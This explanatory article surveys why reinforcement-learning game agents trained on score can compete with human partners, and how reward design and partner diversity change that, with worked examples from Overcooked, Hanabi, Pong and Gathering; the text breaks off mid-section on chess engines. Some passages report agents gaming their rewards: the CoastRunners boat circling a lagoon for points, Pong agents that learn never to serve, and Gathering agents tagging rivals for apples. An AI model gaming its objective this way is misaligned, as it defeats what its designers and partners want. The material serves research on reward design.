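# Why game agents trained to maximise score can compete with their human partners, and how reward design makes them help

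## Rewards, game scores and what it means to help

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. Researchers have used it to build programs that play Go, StarCraft and Dota against human experts. The same training can cause problems when a program plays on the same side as a person, because a program that has learned to collect points may take the ones its teammate was about to collect. Whether it does so depends largely on what the number measures, and researchers have proposed several ways of choosing that measure.

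### The basic terms in one small game

The learning program is the *agent*, and the person on its side is its *human partner*. A game small enough to work out by hand shows what the other terms mean. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses as its running example a foraging game in which robots on a grid collect apples. In this simplified version, the grid is a corridor of eight squares, with apples on squares 1 and 6. The agent's robot starts on square 5, beside the apple on square 6, and the human partner's robot starts on square 8. At each step a player can move one square, pick up an apple from a neighbouring square, or do nothing. The game ends after four steps.

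The *state* is a complete description of the game at one moment, which here means where both robots are and which apples remain. In many games a player gets only an *observation*, a partial description that leaves out, for example, what cards someone holds. An *action* is one of the available moves. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It may always pick the same action in a given state, or it may give each action a probability. After every step the agent receives a *reward*, which in this game is 1 if it has just picked up an apple and 0 otherwise.

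What training tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later ones discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to the field's key concepts, gives two reasons for discounting: a reward now is worth more than a reward later, and an endless sum of undiscounted rewards may not converge to a finite number.

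With γ = 0.9, picking up the near apple at once gives the agent a return of 1 but leaves too little time to fetch the far one. Walking to the far apple takes three moves, so its reward arrives on the fourth step and is discounted to 0.9³ = 0.729.

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state if it keeps to its policy. The action-value, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a now and keeps to its policy afterwards. The difference between them is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state:

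A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose an untrained agent chooses between its two plans with equal probability and then completes the one it chose. The starting state has a value of (1 + 0.729)/2 = 0.8645. Picking up the near apple therefore has an advantage of +0.1355, and setting off for the far one has an advantage of −0.1355. Many training methods raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower the probability of the rest, so this agent will learn to take the near apple. The calculation doesn't include the human partner, even though the partner needed only two steps to pick up that same apple.

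### Whose points count

This calculation uses an *individual reward*, which rewards the agent for what it collects itself. Designers can instead use a *shared reward*, which gives every team member the same amount regardless of who did the work. Suppose each apple collected gives both players a reward of 1, and the partner goes straight for the near apple and picks it up on the second step if it is still there.

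| Agent's plan | Apples for the agent | Apples for the partner | Agent's return, individual reward | Agent's return, shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the near apple | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Walk to the far apple | 1 | 1 | 0.729 | 1.629 |

With the corridor, the apples and the learning method unchanged, the shared reward reverses the signs of the advantages. Taking the near apple now has an advantage of −0.3145, and walking away from it has an advantage of +0.3145.

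A *mixed reward* lies between the two and is the agent's own points plus the partner's points multiplied by a weight w. Walking to the far apple then gives a return of 0.729 + 0.9w, which exceeds 1 when w is above roughly 0.30. At w = 1 the mixed reward equals the shared reward.

Game theorists classify games by how the players' rewards are related. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a common-reward game, all players receive the same reward. General-sum games place no restriction on how rewards are related, and foraging for individual reward is one example. Albrecht and colleagues note that individual reward can lead players to try to collect items before others can. But players may also cooperate. In the full game, every robot and every apple has a level, and robots can pick up a high-level apple only if they stand beside it together and their levels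 add up to at least the apple's level. Players who compete for low-level apples therefore work together to collect high-level ones.

Shared reward creates a problem called credit assignment. If three robots try to pick up an apple and only two contribute, all three receive the same reward, and the learning algorithm has to determine whose actions produced it.

An agent also needs somebody to practise with. Sessions with people are slow and expensive, so developers often use *self-play*. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as training in which the agent's partners and opponents are copies or past versions of itself. (Some writers also use the term when the players only share a learning algorithm.) Under a shared reward in the corridor, a well-trained copy acting as the partner picks up the near apple every time, so the agent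 learns to leave it. A real person may hesitate or wander off. If the person would pick up that apple in fewer than about 30 per cent of games, the team's return would be higher if the agent took it, but the agent can't learn this by practising with copies that always pick it up.

### Competitors and helpers

It is safer to define competing and helping by an agent's effects than by its intentions, because its reward may contain nothing about the partner. The agent in the corridor, for example, takes the near apple because 1 is more than 0.729. A *competitor* is an agent whose behaviour lowers what its human partner achieves, compared with a stated baseline, and a *helper* is one whose behaviour raises it. Both are on the person's side in the game, so "competitor" here does not mean an opponent.

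The quantity to look at is the *human gain*:

human gain = (partner's expected return with the agent) − (partner's expected return with a baseline agent)

The partner's return here is the sum of *human reward*, which measures how far the person's own goals in the game are met. Human gain is positive for an agent that helps the person and negative for one that competes with them.

Whether an agent counts as a helper or a competitor can depend on both the baseline and the choice of goals. Suppose the partner in the corridor cares only about the apples the partner collects, and the baseline is a robot that stands still. With the idle robot, the partner gets one apple. An agent that takes the near apple leaves the partner with none, so it is a competitor. An agent that walks to the far apple leaves the partner with one, so it is neither a competitor nor a helper. If the baseline is instead the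 apple-taking agent, the walking agent is a helper, because the partner gets one apple rather than none. If the partner cares about the team's total, the walking agent is a helper even when the baseline is the idle robot, because the total rises from one to two. The apple-taking agent is then no longer a competitor, because the total stays at one. A claim that an agent "helps people" therefore means little unless it specifies the baseline and the people's goals.

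Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, use a toy scenario to illustrate the choice an agent faces. An agent and a human stand on either side of an obstacle, and their team's task is to obtain a coin. Only the agent can move the obstacle, and either of two moves will complete the task. It can push the obstacle towards the human, pass through and take the coin, or it can pull the obstacle back to its own side so that the human can get the coin.

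If the reward is 1 for the coin no matter who picks it up, pushing and pulling have the same return, provided they take equally long. But if pulling and then waiting for the person takes one extra step, discounting at 0.9 cuts the return of that plan to 0.9, and the agent learns to push. So even a reward that doesn't depend on who gets the coin can leave the person with nothing to do. Gao and colleagues call an objective built only on the task "self-centered". Their alternative adds the human's return, multiplied by a balancing weight α (alpha), to the task return. With the extra step and a human reward of 1 for getting the coin, pulling then has a return of 0.9(1 + α), which exceeds the return of 1 from pushing when α is above about 0.11.

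Whether the pushing agent counts as a competitor also depends on the baseline. If the person cannot get past the obstacle alone, they would not get the coin with an agent that stands still either. The pushing agent takes nothing away compared with that agent, so it is a competitor only when compared with the pulling agent. Gao and colleagues use the same person playing with the original, score-trained agent as their baseline, and they train the new agent on its gains over that baseline.

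The coin example is only an illustration, but the same paper describes a case from actual play in *Honor of Kings*, a battle game between teams of five. The score-trained agent competed with a participant for a monster that yields resources, and the participant missed out. The retrained agent left the monster alone, and the participant got it. A similar effect appears in average scores. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) had people catch moving targets alongside rule-based programs. When targets were scarce, people scored more with any of four other programs than with one that didn't take their actions into account.

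### The score as a stand-in

Even after deciding whose points to reward, a designer still has to ask whether points are the right thing to reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*. Most people would take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

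The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It did not finish the race, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players. The learning method had worked as intended, but the score it was maximising was flawed. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei concluded in their account that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants an agent to do, so designers use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure.

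The *CoastRunners* agent had no partner. When an agent does have one, the designer's proxy must also represent what the partner wants, which may not be winning. When Gao and colleagues asked 30 experienced *Honor of Kings* players which goals they pursued, a high "most valuable player" score drew more votes than victory. In the target-catching game, the program that ignored people produced the highest team score when targets were scarce, but Mayer and colleagues found that people chose it least often.

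### Overcooked and Hanabi

Much of the research on agents and unfamiliar partners uses two games, both with a shared reward.

*Overcooked* is a commercial video game in which players control chefs in one kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version for research. Players put three onions in a pot, leave them to cook for 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and serve it. Every player then receives a reward of 20, no matter who cooked the soup. Each player has six actions: four directions of movement, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the chef is facing.

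The difficulty comes from the five floor plans. In Cramped Room, the chefs easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each chef is better placed for a different job. In Coordination Ring, they have to circulate without blocking each other, and in Forced Coordination, neither can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, the less obvious strategy is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

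Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that failures with new partners in this version came largely from situations that training had not covered. They released a successor with chance events and information that only some players have. The strongest results on it are from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), in which Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues had language models write policies as code and revise them after self-play trials. On all six layouts tested, these policies scored higher than earlier methods when paired with independently produced programs. These tests did not include human partners.

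*Hanabi* is a cooperative card game for two to five players, and Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours; each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players see everybody's cards except their own. On each turn a player does one of three things:

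- give a hint, which points out all of one partner's cards of a chosen colour or rank and uses up one of the team's eight information tokens;
- discard a card and draw another, which recovers a token;
- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit.

The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, and under the published rules it scores 0 if it loses all three lives.

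Players have too few tokens to spell out the colour and rank of every card the team needs, so good players also read meaning into the choice of hint: a partner who points out a single red card probably means that it is safe to play. Such understandings are conventions, and two teams can settle on different ones. Hanabi therefore tests whether an agent can understand its partners and be understood by them. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses the game to study play with people. Bots stand in for the human players, and according to Chirra and colleagues, these bots learned from more than 147,000 games played by humans.

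## How maximising score produces competition with a partner

An agent that maximises a score can compete with its human partner for three reasons. When the reward counts only the agent's own points and there is little to collect, anything the partner takes reduces what the agent can score. When the reward counts the team's points and the agent is the stronger player, the team may score most if the agent does everything. When the partner wants something that earns no points, the agent's reward is the same whether or not the partner gets it. Real games often combine these causes, and fixing one may not fix another.

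### Individual reward and scarce targets

In Case 1, target A is worth 10 points and target B is worth 4. The agent has time to reach only one. The human partner cannot reach B, but will reach A if the agent leaves it.

| Agent's choice | Agent's points | Partner's points | Team's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Take B, leave A | 4 | 10 | 14 |

An agent with an individual reward takes A because it scores 10 points from A and 4 from B. An agent with a shared reward takes B because the team scores 14 points from B and 10 from A. Taking A instead of B leaves the team with 4 fewer points and the partner with 10 fewer. The partner would have scored 10 points if the agent had stood still, so by that baseline an agent that takes A is competing with its partner.

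The agent takes A only because it is the most valuable target within reach. If a third target worth 12 appeared near the agent, the agent would take that one instead and the partner would catch A. The agent would still be rewarded only for its own score, but there would be no conflict. Competition in Case 1 therefore needs both an individual reward and a shortage of good targets.

### Shared reward and a stronger agent

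Case 2 keeps the same two targets but makes the agent fast enough to reach both. If the agent leaves A, the partner now catches it with a probability of only 0.8.

| Agent's choice | Agent's points | Partner's expected points | Team's expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A and B | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Take B, leave A | 4 | 8 | 12 |

In Case 1, the shared reward was enough to make the agent leave A alone. In this case, however, the agent takes everything under either reward, which leaves the partner with nothing to do.

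The agent takes A even when the partner is very reliable. If the partner catches A with probability p, leaving it gives the team 4 + 10p points on average, which for every p below 1 is less than the 14 the team gets when the agent takes A. With a partner who catches A 99 times in 100, taking it raises the team's score by 0.1 points on average and lowers the partner's score by 9.9. The agent would leave A to this partner if its reward counted the partner's points for sufficiently more than its own, but a shared reward counts them equally.

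The agent's own ability does matter. Suppose the slower agent from Case 1 had this same partner. Taking A would give the team 10 points and leaving it would give 12, so under a shared reward the agent would leave it. It would leave A to any partner with a success rate above 0.6. If a developer then made the agent faster and changed nothing else, it would take A every time. For taking A to be the better choice, the agent must also be more reliable than its partner. If the faster agent caught A only 70% of the time, trying for it would bring the team 11 points on average, and leaving it to the partner would bring 12.

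Again, whether the fast agent counts as a helper depends on the partner's goals. Compared with an idle agent, it raises the team's expected total from 8 to 14 but leaves the partner with no catches.

A related problem can appear when both players are learning programs. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call it the "lazy agent" problem. One player learns something useful, and the other then learns to do very little because its experiments get in the first player's way and lower the team's reward. In their example, a two-player football team is rewarded for the number of goals, and the weaker player learns not to shoot because its shots lead to worse results on average. In their experiments, the lazy player made the team inefficient. Better learning methods can help with a lazy player. In Case 2, however, the partner's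 idleness is part of the highest-scoring plan, so better learning methods would only make the agent more certain to take both targets.

Evidence from *Overcooked*, a cooking game with a shared reward, suggests that a team can score highly with little real teamwork. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) paired leading agents with human participants and with learned models of human play, and measured both the score and how much the players relied on each other's actions to reach the shared goal. Reliance was consistently low, even with agents that earlier work had described as cooperative because of their scores, and it did not necessarily rise with the score. A human can still be active when reliance is low, since two players can each make soup without needing the other. But these results mean that a developer can't tell from a shared score whether the agent left its partner a useful part to play.

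### Goals that earn no points

In both cases the partner's catches appeared somewhere in the score, but many things that people want from a game don't appear in it at all. A beginner may want to practise a difficult catch, and another player may want to explore the map before the round ends. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) represents this with two reward functions for one game. The agent maximises the task reward, and its partner maximises a hidden reward of their own. With a suitable hidden reward, this model can reproduce any human behaviour that is consistent and does not adapt to the agent.

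An agent can work against a goal left out of its reward if it can trade that goal for points. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a general result. Suppose that people care about L attributes of the world, and that an agent maximises a proxy that rises with each of J of them, where J is smaller than L. If this process settles at some point, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum there. Roughly, if a missing attribute were above its minimum, the agent could score higher by converting some of it into something the proxy includes, so the process would not yet have settled.

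In a game, the missing attribute might be the number of catches left for the partner. Each catch the agent takes over slightly raises the expected score, so in Case 2 the partner is left with none. The theorem applies only when the agent can raise the score by reducing the missing attribute. If the partner wants to explore a corner of the map that has no points, a score-maximising agent has no reason to interfere.

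Training with human partners would not by itself solve the problem. Gao and colleagues point out that an agent can train with a human teammate and still be rewarded only for the task. It then adapts to the person only as far as this helps complete the task. Their *Honor of Kings* agent, which competed with its human teammate for a monster, was trained only to win.

### Changing only the reward in Pong

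The calculations above assume an agent that finds the best plan. Real agents learn imperfectly, and their behaviour also depends on the game and the learning method. To isolate the effect of the reward, an experimenter has to change only the reward. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues did this in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), using the video game *Pong*, in which two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball across the screen.

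A separate deep Q-network controlled each paddle. This neural network takes in the screen image and estimates the value Q of each possible action: up, down, stand still or "fire", which launches the ball. The two networks interacted only through the game. Both learned at the same time, for 50 rounds of 250,000 steps.

Only ρ (rho), the reward for getting the ball past the other player, changed. The player who missed the ball always received −1.

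| Event | Rewards in ordinary Pong (left, right) | General form (left, right) | Rewards in cooperative Pong (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left player scores | +1, −1 | ρ, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Right player scores | −1, +1 | −1, ρ | −1, −1 |

With ρ = +1, the game is the normal zero-sum version. With ρ = −1, both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, so their interests are identical. Tampuu and colleagues trained agents at these two values and seven in between.

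They then had each trained pair play ten games and took three measurements. The first, paddle bounces per point, is the number of times the players hit the ball before one of them misses. The second, wall bounces per paddle bounce, shows how often players send the ball off at an angle instead of straight across. The third, serving time, is the number of frames before the player who just scored launches the next ball.

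| ρ | Paddle bounces per point | Wall bounces per paddle bounce | Serving time (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.75 | 7.58 | 0.83 | 129 |
| +0.5 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| +0.25 | 4.49 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

The agents rallied for about seven hits under the ordinary reward, often hitting the ball at an angle. Under the cooperative reward, they passed the ball almost perfectly straight, and rallies averaged more than 650 hits. In some rallies, both paddles moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball back and forth along it. Staying at the edge helps because the agents still made occasional random moves, and a paddle there can drift in only one direction.

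Rallies became shorter as ρ fell from +0.5 to 0, lengthened slightly as it fell to −0.5, and then jumped from about 6 hits to about 400. A designer who stopped at −0.5, most of the way towards cooperation, would therefore have seen shorter rallies than under the ordinary reward. Rally length also varied widely at the cooperative end. At ρ = −1, the mean was 655 hits and the spread around it was 543, because the agents sustained an endless rally in some exchanges but not in others.

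As a side effect, agents trained with ρ at or below zero learned not to serve. If neither agent ever chooses to serve, random moves launch the ball after slightly more than 400 frames on average, and the serving time for each of these values of ρ was close to that figure or above it. The agents learned this because no event in the game earns a positive reward when ρ is zero or negative, and an agent that never plays can't lose the ball. Discounting also makes delay attractive. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a penalty of 1 that arrives 100 steps later counts as only 0.37.

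Tampuu and colleagues wanted the agents to keep the ball in play for as long as possible, but the reward they chose penalised losing the ball. Agents could avoid that penalty either by sustaining a rally or by not starting one, and they learned to do both. An agent that avoids starting rallies might well seem unhelpful to a human partner.

The game and the learning method stayed the same, so the difference in play between ρ = +1 and ρ = −1 is good evidence that changing the reward can change how agents play. The exact values at which behaviour changed are less certain, partly because all ten games for each value used the same pair of trained networks. Those games show how much play varied from game to game, but not how much retraining would have changed the result. The networks also made systematic errors. Two equally good players should expect a return of about zero in the zero-sum game,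 but both networks usually predicted about 0.5. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that cooperation might have appeared at higher values of ρ if the estimates had been more accurate.

The experiment provides much less evidence about human partners. In ordinary *Pong* the two players are opponents, so the agents at ρ = +1 were not taking anything from a teammate. The cooperative agents had also learned together from the start, over millions of steps. A person who took over one paddle would not know to rally along the top edge, and the remaining agent would never have played with a partner who did anything else.

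### Scarcity and aggression in Gathering

In *Pong* the agents received a reward for beating the other player. Competition can also emerge when the reward isn't based on the other player. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied this with a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 to the agent that picks it up, and grows back after a set number of frames. The agents can also fire a beam straight ahead. An agent hit twice is "tagged" and leaves the game for a while. Neither agent is rewarded for a tag, so an agent's only reason to fire is to have the apples to itself.

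Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. After 40 million steps of training, they counted how often each agent fired while both were in the game. Agents fired more when apples were scarce or the time-out was long. These differences mostly appeared early in training, and when further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

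A rough calculation, with invented numbers, shows why both settings matter. Suppose a player can pick up at most one apple every two steps, hunting down the other player takes 10 steps away from collecting, and a tag lasts 25 steps.

- **Scarce apples.** One apple grows every 5 steps. Two players who share get 0.1 apples per step each, while a player alone gets 0.2. A tag gains 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 apples and costs 10 × 0.1 = 1 apple, so it pays.
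- **Scarce apples, short time-out.** If a tag lasts only 5 steps, it gains 0.5 apples and still costs 1, so it doesn't pay.
- **Plentiful apples.** Two apples grow at every step. Each player is already collecting as fast as possible, at 0.5 apples per step. A tag gains nothing and costs 5 apples.

Tagging sets an agent back at first and benefits it later. As this would suggest, Leibo and colleagues found that agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive. But when apples were too plentiful for a single agent to keep up with, even the most far-sighted agents did not learn to attack.

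In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) also found that agents with larger neural networks fired more at every level of scarcity. They suggest that this is because aggression is the harder skill. An agent can collect apples while mostly ignoring the other player, but to tag that player it has to track and aim at a moving target. But in Wolfpack, a second game in the same study, two wolves earn more if they are close together when they catch their prey. Cooperation is the harder skill in that game, and agents with larger networks cooperated more.

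Leibo and colleagues also tested what kind of game these agents were playing. They labelled agents from the settings that produced little aggression cooperators and those from the most aggressive settings defectors, then played them against each other in every combination and recorded the average returns. In most of the settings where individual and collective interests conflicted, the returns had the pattern of a prisoner's dilemma. In the textbook version of that game, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, but a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they cooperate than if they both defect.

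In Gathering, a defector who meets a cooperator can tag the cooperator to remove it and then take all the apples. Two defectors keep tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a cooperator facing a defector does not get. An agent trained with an aggressive partner therefore has an incentive to become aggressive too, even if it will later play with a peaceful human.

Gathering shows that individual reward and scarcity are enough to make an agent attack another player, even when attacking earns no reward. It does not show how much a person would lose, because the other agent in each pair had millions of steps to learn to dodge and fire back, while a person may play only a few rounds. People may also retaliate, stop playing, or share out of politeness. In addition, the two agents were not a team, and the game had no common score.

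### Newer versions of the apple games

Researchers still use games of this kind to test agents with individual rewards. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects nine fast-running games in which individual and collective interests conflict. In one, Coins, two players each have their own colour of coin, and a player who takes a coin of the other's colour causes the other a loss. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses Gathering itself, but language models write the policies. As in 2017, players can share the apples or attack, and attacks waste time and lower the total.

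The closest thing to a recent replication uses a related game, Harvest, in which apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, so agents that strip an area bare destroy their own supply. Agents can also tag each other, again for no reward. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a reward of 1 for every apple it ate. Agents trained with deep Q-networks, the method used in both *Pong* and Gathering, first stripped the apples and then gradually learned to avoid each other, as Perolat and colleagues had reported in 2017. Agents trained with PPO, a newer method that adjusts the policy directly, kept over-harvesting even after prolonged training, and changing the training settings did not help.

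So the same reward in the same game can lead to different behaviour, depending on how the agents learn. This limits what we can conclude from *Pong*. The reward can cause competition, but we can't predict an agent's behaviour from the reward alone.

Caftory and colleagues then kept PPO and replaced the reward. They trained a separate model to predict which of two complete games had gone better for the group, and rewarded each agent according to that model. The agents stopped over-harvesting. In one version, the model had learned to give a lower reward for eating an apple with no others around it, the act that does the most damage to future growth. This suggests that the apple-counting reward was part of the problem. It isn't as clean a test as *Pong*, though, because the new model also learned from a store of earlier games, which Caftory and colleagues think may have helped the agents recover.

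A better learning method will not necessarily remove the conflict. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) note in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that modern refinements make training steadier, but that each agent still maximises only its own return.

The conflict does not depend on this kind of training. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) put language-model agents into versions of Harvest and of Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river. The prompt told some agents to care only about their own score and others to care about the group, but the game scored every agent individually. Both games still met the standard conditions for a social dilemma: a group of cooperators did better than a group of defectors, but the scoring rule let an individual gain by defecting.

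### The effect of scarcity on human players

All of these experiments concern programs playing with other programs. The target-catching game of Mayer and colleagues offers a partial check with people, because it varied the number of targets, with at most 5 on the screen at once in one version and at most 15 in the other. People scored worst with the program that ignored its partner. That program also took more of the targets they were already chasing than any other program did. In the 15-target version, the choice of program made less difference to people's scores. Those who had to choose between two programs were put off by these "steals" only when targets were scarce. We would expect this from Case 1 and Gathering.

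A program can be more considerate without giving up much of the team's score. With few targets, one of the considerate programs scored almost as much for the team as the program that ignored people. With many targets, it scored slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. These programs were rule-based, not trained, so the experiment measures how much worse it is for a person to play with an agent that ignores them, not how often training on a score would produce such an agent.

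## Why agents with a shared score can still be poor partners

The competition described so far came from rewards that counted the wrong player's points or left out something the person wanted. But an agent with a suitable reward can still get in its human partner's way, because it learned to play with partners who behave differently from people. In *Overcooked*, the players share the reward for every soup, so neither gains by obstructing the other. Agents trained in self-play still walk into people, or wait at one pot while the person fills another.

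A developer makes two choices that matter here. Training searches for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = the average, over training partners, of the expected return when π plays with that partner

The reward determines what counts towards the return. The developer also chooses the training partners, and in self-play the only partner is a copy of π. An agent has a *wrong objective* if its return leaves out or undervalues what matters to the person. It has a *wrong expectation* if its training partners behaved unlike the person. (The agent need not contain any explicit prediction. "Expectation" means only that its policy suits one kind of partner.)

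### Mistakes by opponents and mistakes by partners

Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft, but it can fail when the agent has a human teammate. Carroll and colleagues explain why with two small games in which first the agent and then the human chooses left or right.

In the zero-sum game, the human wants the agent's score to be low. If the agent goes right, a good opponent goes left and the agent scores 3. The agent would score less by going left, so it goes right. If the human then goes right by mistake, the agent scores 7. An opponent's mistake can only raise the agent's score, so an agent that has prepared for a perfect opponent will score at least as well against a weaker one.

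In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score. The agent goes left because a good partner would then complete the plan and both players would score 8. The human goes left by mistake, and both players get 1, the worst result in the game.

The best choice now depends on how likely the mistake is. Suppose going right gives both players 5 whatever the human does. If the human completes the plan with probability q, going left gives 8q + (1 − q) = 1 + 7q on average, which is more than 5 only when q is above about 0.57. As in the apple corridor, copies of the agent play their part almost every time, so the agent learns to go left. With a person who completes the plan 30 per cent of the time, going left gives only 3.1 on average. The reward is correct, but the value of q the agent learned from its copies is too high for this person.

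Self-play also provides less varied experience in cooperative games than in zero-sum ones. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that zero-sum training rewards each copy for exploiting the other's weaknesses, which keeps producing new situations. In a cooperative game with several good strategies, neither copy gains by switching once both have settled on one. The agent may therefore never learn how to play with a partner who uses a different strategy.

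### Training with a model of human play

To test whether this matters, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing *Overcooked* and kept between 12 and 17 games for each kitchen. They split the games into two groups and trained a neural network on each to imitate human play. One network served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a human in the tests, so an agent could not succeed just by learning the quirks of its training partner.

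The experiment compared three kinds of agent, all rewarded for the team's soups. One trained in self-play, another in a small population of agents, and the third with the human model. When paired with the stand-in for a human player, the self-play and population agents scored far less than they did with their usual partners, and they struggled to match even a network that only imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better.

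Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. Teams with the human-model agent scored highest in three kitchens and about as high as the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learned to work around the other agents' habits. The analysis excluded 41 games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

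In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there for the person to deliver a soup while the person was filling the bottom pot. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent gains nothing from these collisions, though to the person they may feel like competition for space. The human-model agent used both pots and usually adapted to the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

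In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent human model from the start never learned to play well. They let the model earn the reward alone, much like the "lazy agent" in a football team. Carroll and colleagues therefore started most agents in self-play and introduced the human model gradually.

### Human-like partners or simply more variety

The human model may have helped because it resembled people, or because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, but they proposed training one agent to play in any kitchen, which would provide evidence about it.

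Later work suggests that variety matters more than they concluded. Gessler and colleagues kept both the reward and self-play, and changed only the starting positions of the training games. They took these positions from games between independently trained agents, so each agent practised in situations that an unfamiliar partner might create. The table gives average scores in the three kitchens where ordinary self-play agents had trouble with unfamiliar partners.

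| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with usual partner | Ordinary self-play, with unfamiliar agent | Varied starts, with unfamiliar agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Varied starts alone more than doubled the score in two of the three kitchens. But the unfamiliar partners were trained with the same method, so they may be easier to play with than people.

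Jha and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one Carroll's team had proposed. They trained agents in self-play across kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. When paired with real people, these agents scored higher than agents trained with a varied population in a single kitchen, and people rated them as better cooperators. An agent can therefore become better at working with people without training on human data.

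Training agents in varied kitchens does not entirely remove the problem. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that agents trained this way still form different habits. From the same position in Coordination Ring, some go clockwise and others anticlockwise. They used six such agents, and less-trained versions of them, as partners for a new agent. They also trained the new agent to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner.

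Seventy-three people played with this agent and five alternatives. It achieved the highest average score, and people rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to interfere. It also adjusted to its partner's skill in tests with other programs. In one position, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, but with a poorly trained partner it preferred the pot that needed only one more onion, which ensured that at least one soup would cook.

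Researchers are still looking for better ways to vary the partners that agents train with. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, block off some game states during training so that agents meet many kinds of imperfect partner, and they report strong results with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) builds training partners from the known limits of human perception and movement. Its agents matched the strongest alternatives when playing with other programs, but the planned study with people has not yet been done.

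### Strong chess engines with weak partners

A partner may share the agent's plan but lack the skill to carry it out. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studies this with two forms of chess in which a strong engine and a weak one play on the same side. In *tag team*, a coin flip before each move decides which partner makes it, and the partners cannot consult. In *hand and brain*, the strong engine chooses a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak one chooses a move for a piece of that type.

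The standard strong engine was Leela, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself and plays at a superhuman level. The weak engine was a version of Maia trained to imitate human players at roughly the 20th percentile on the website Lichess.

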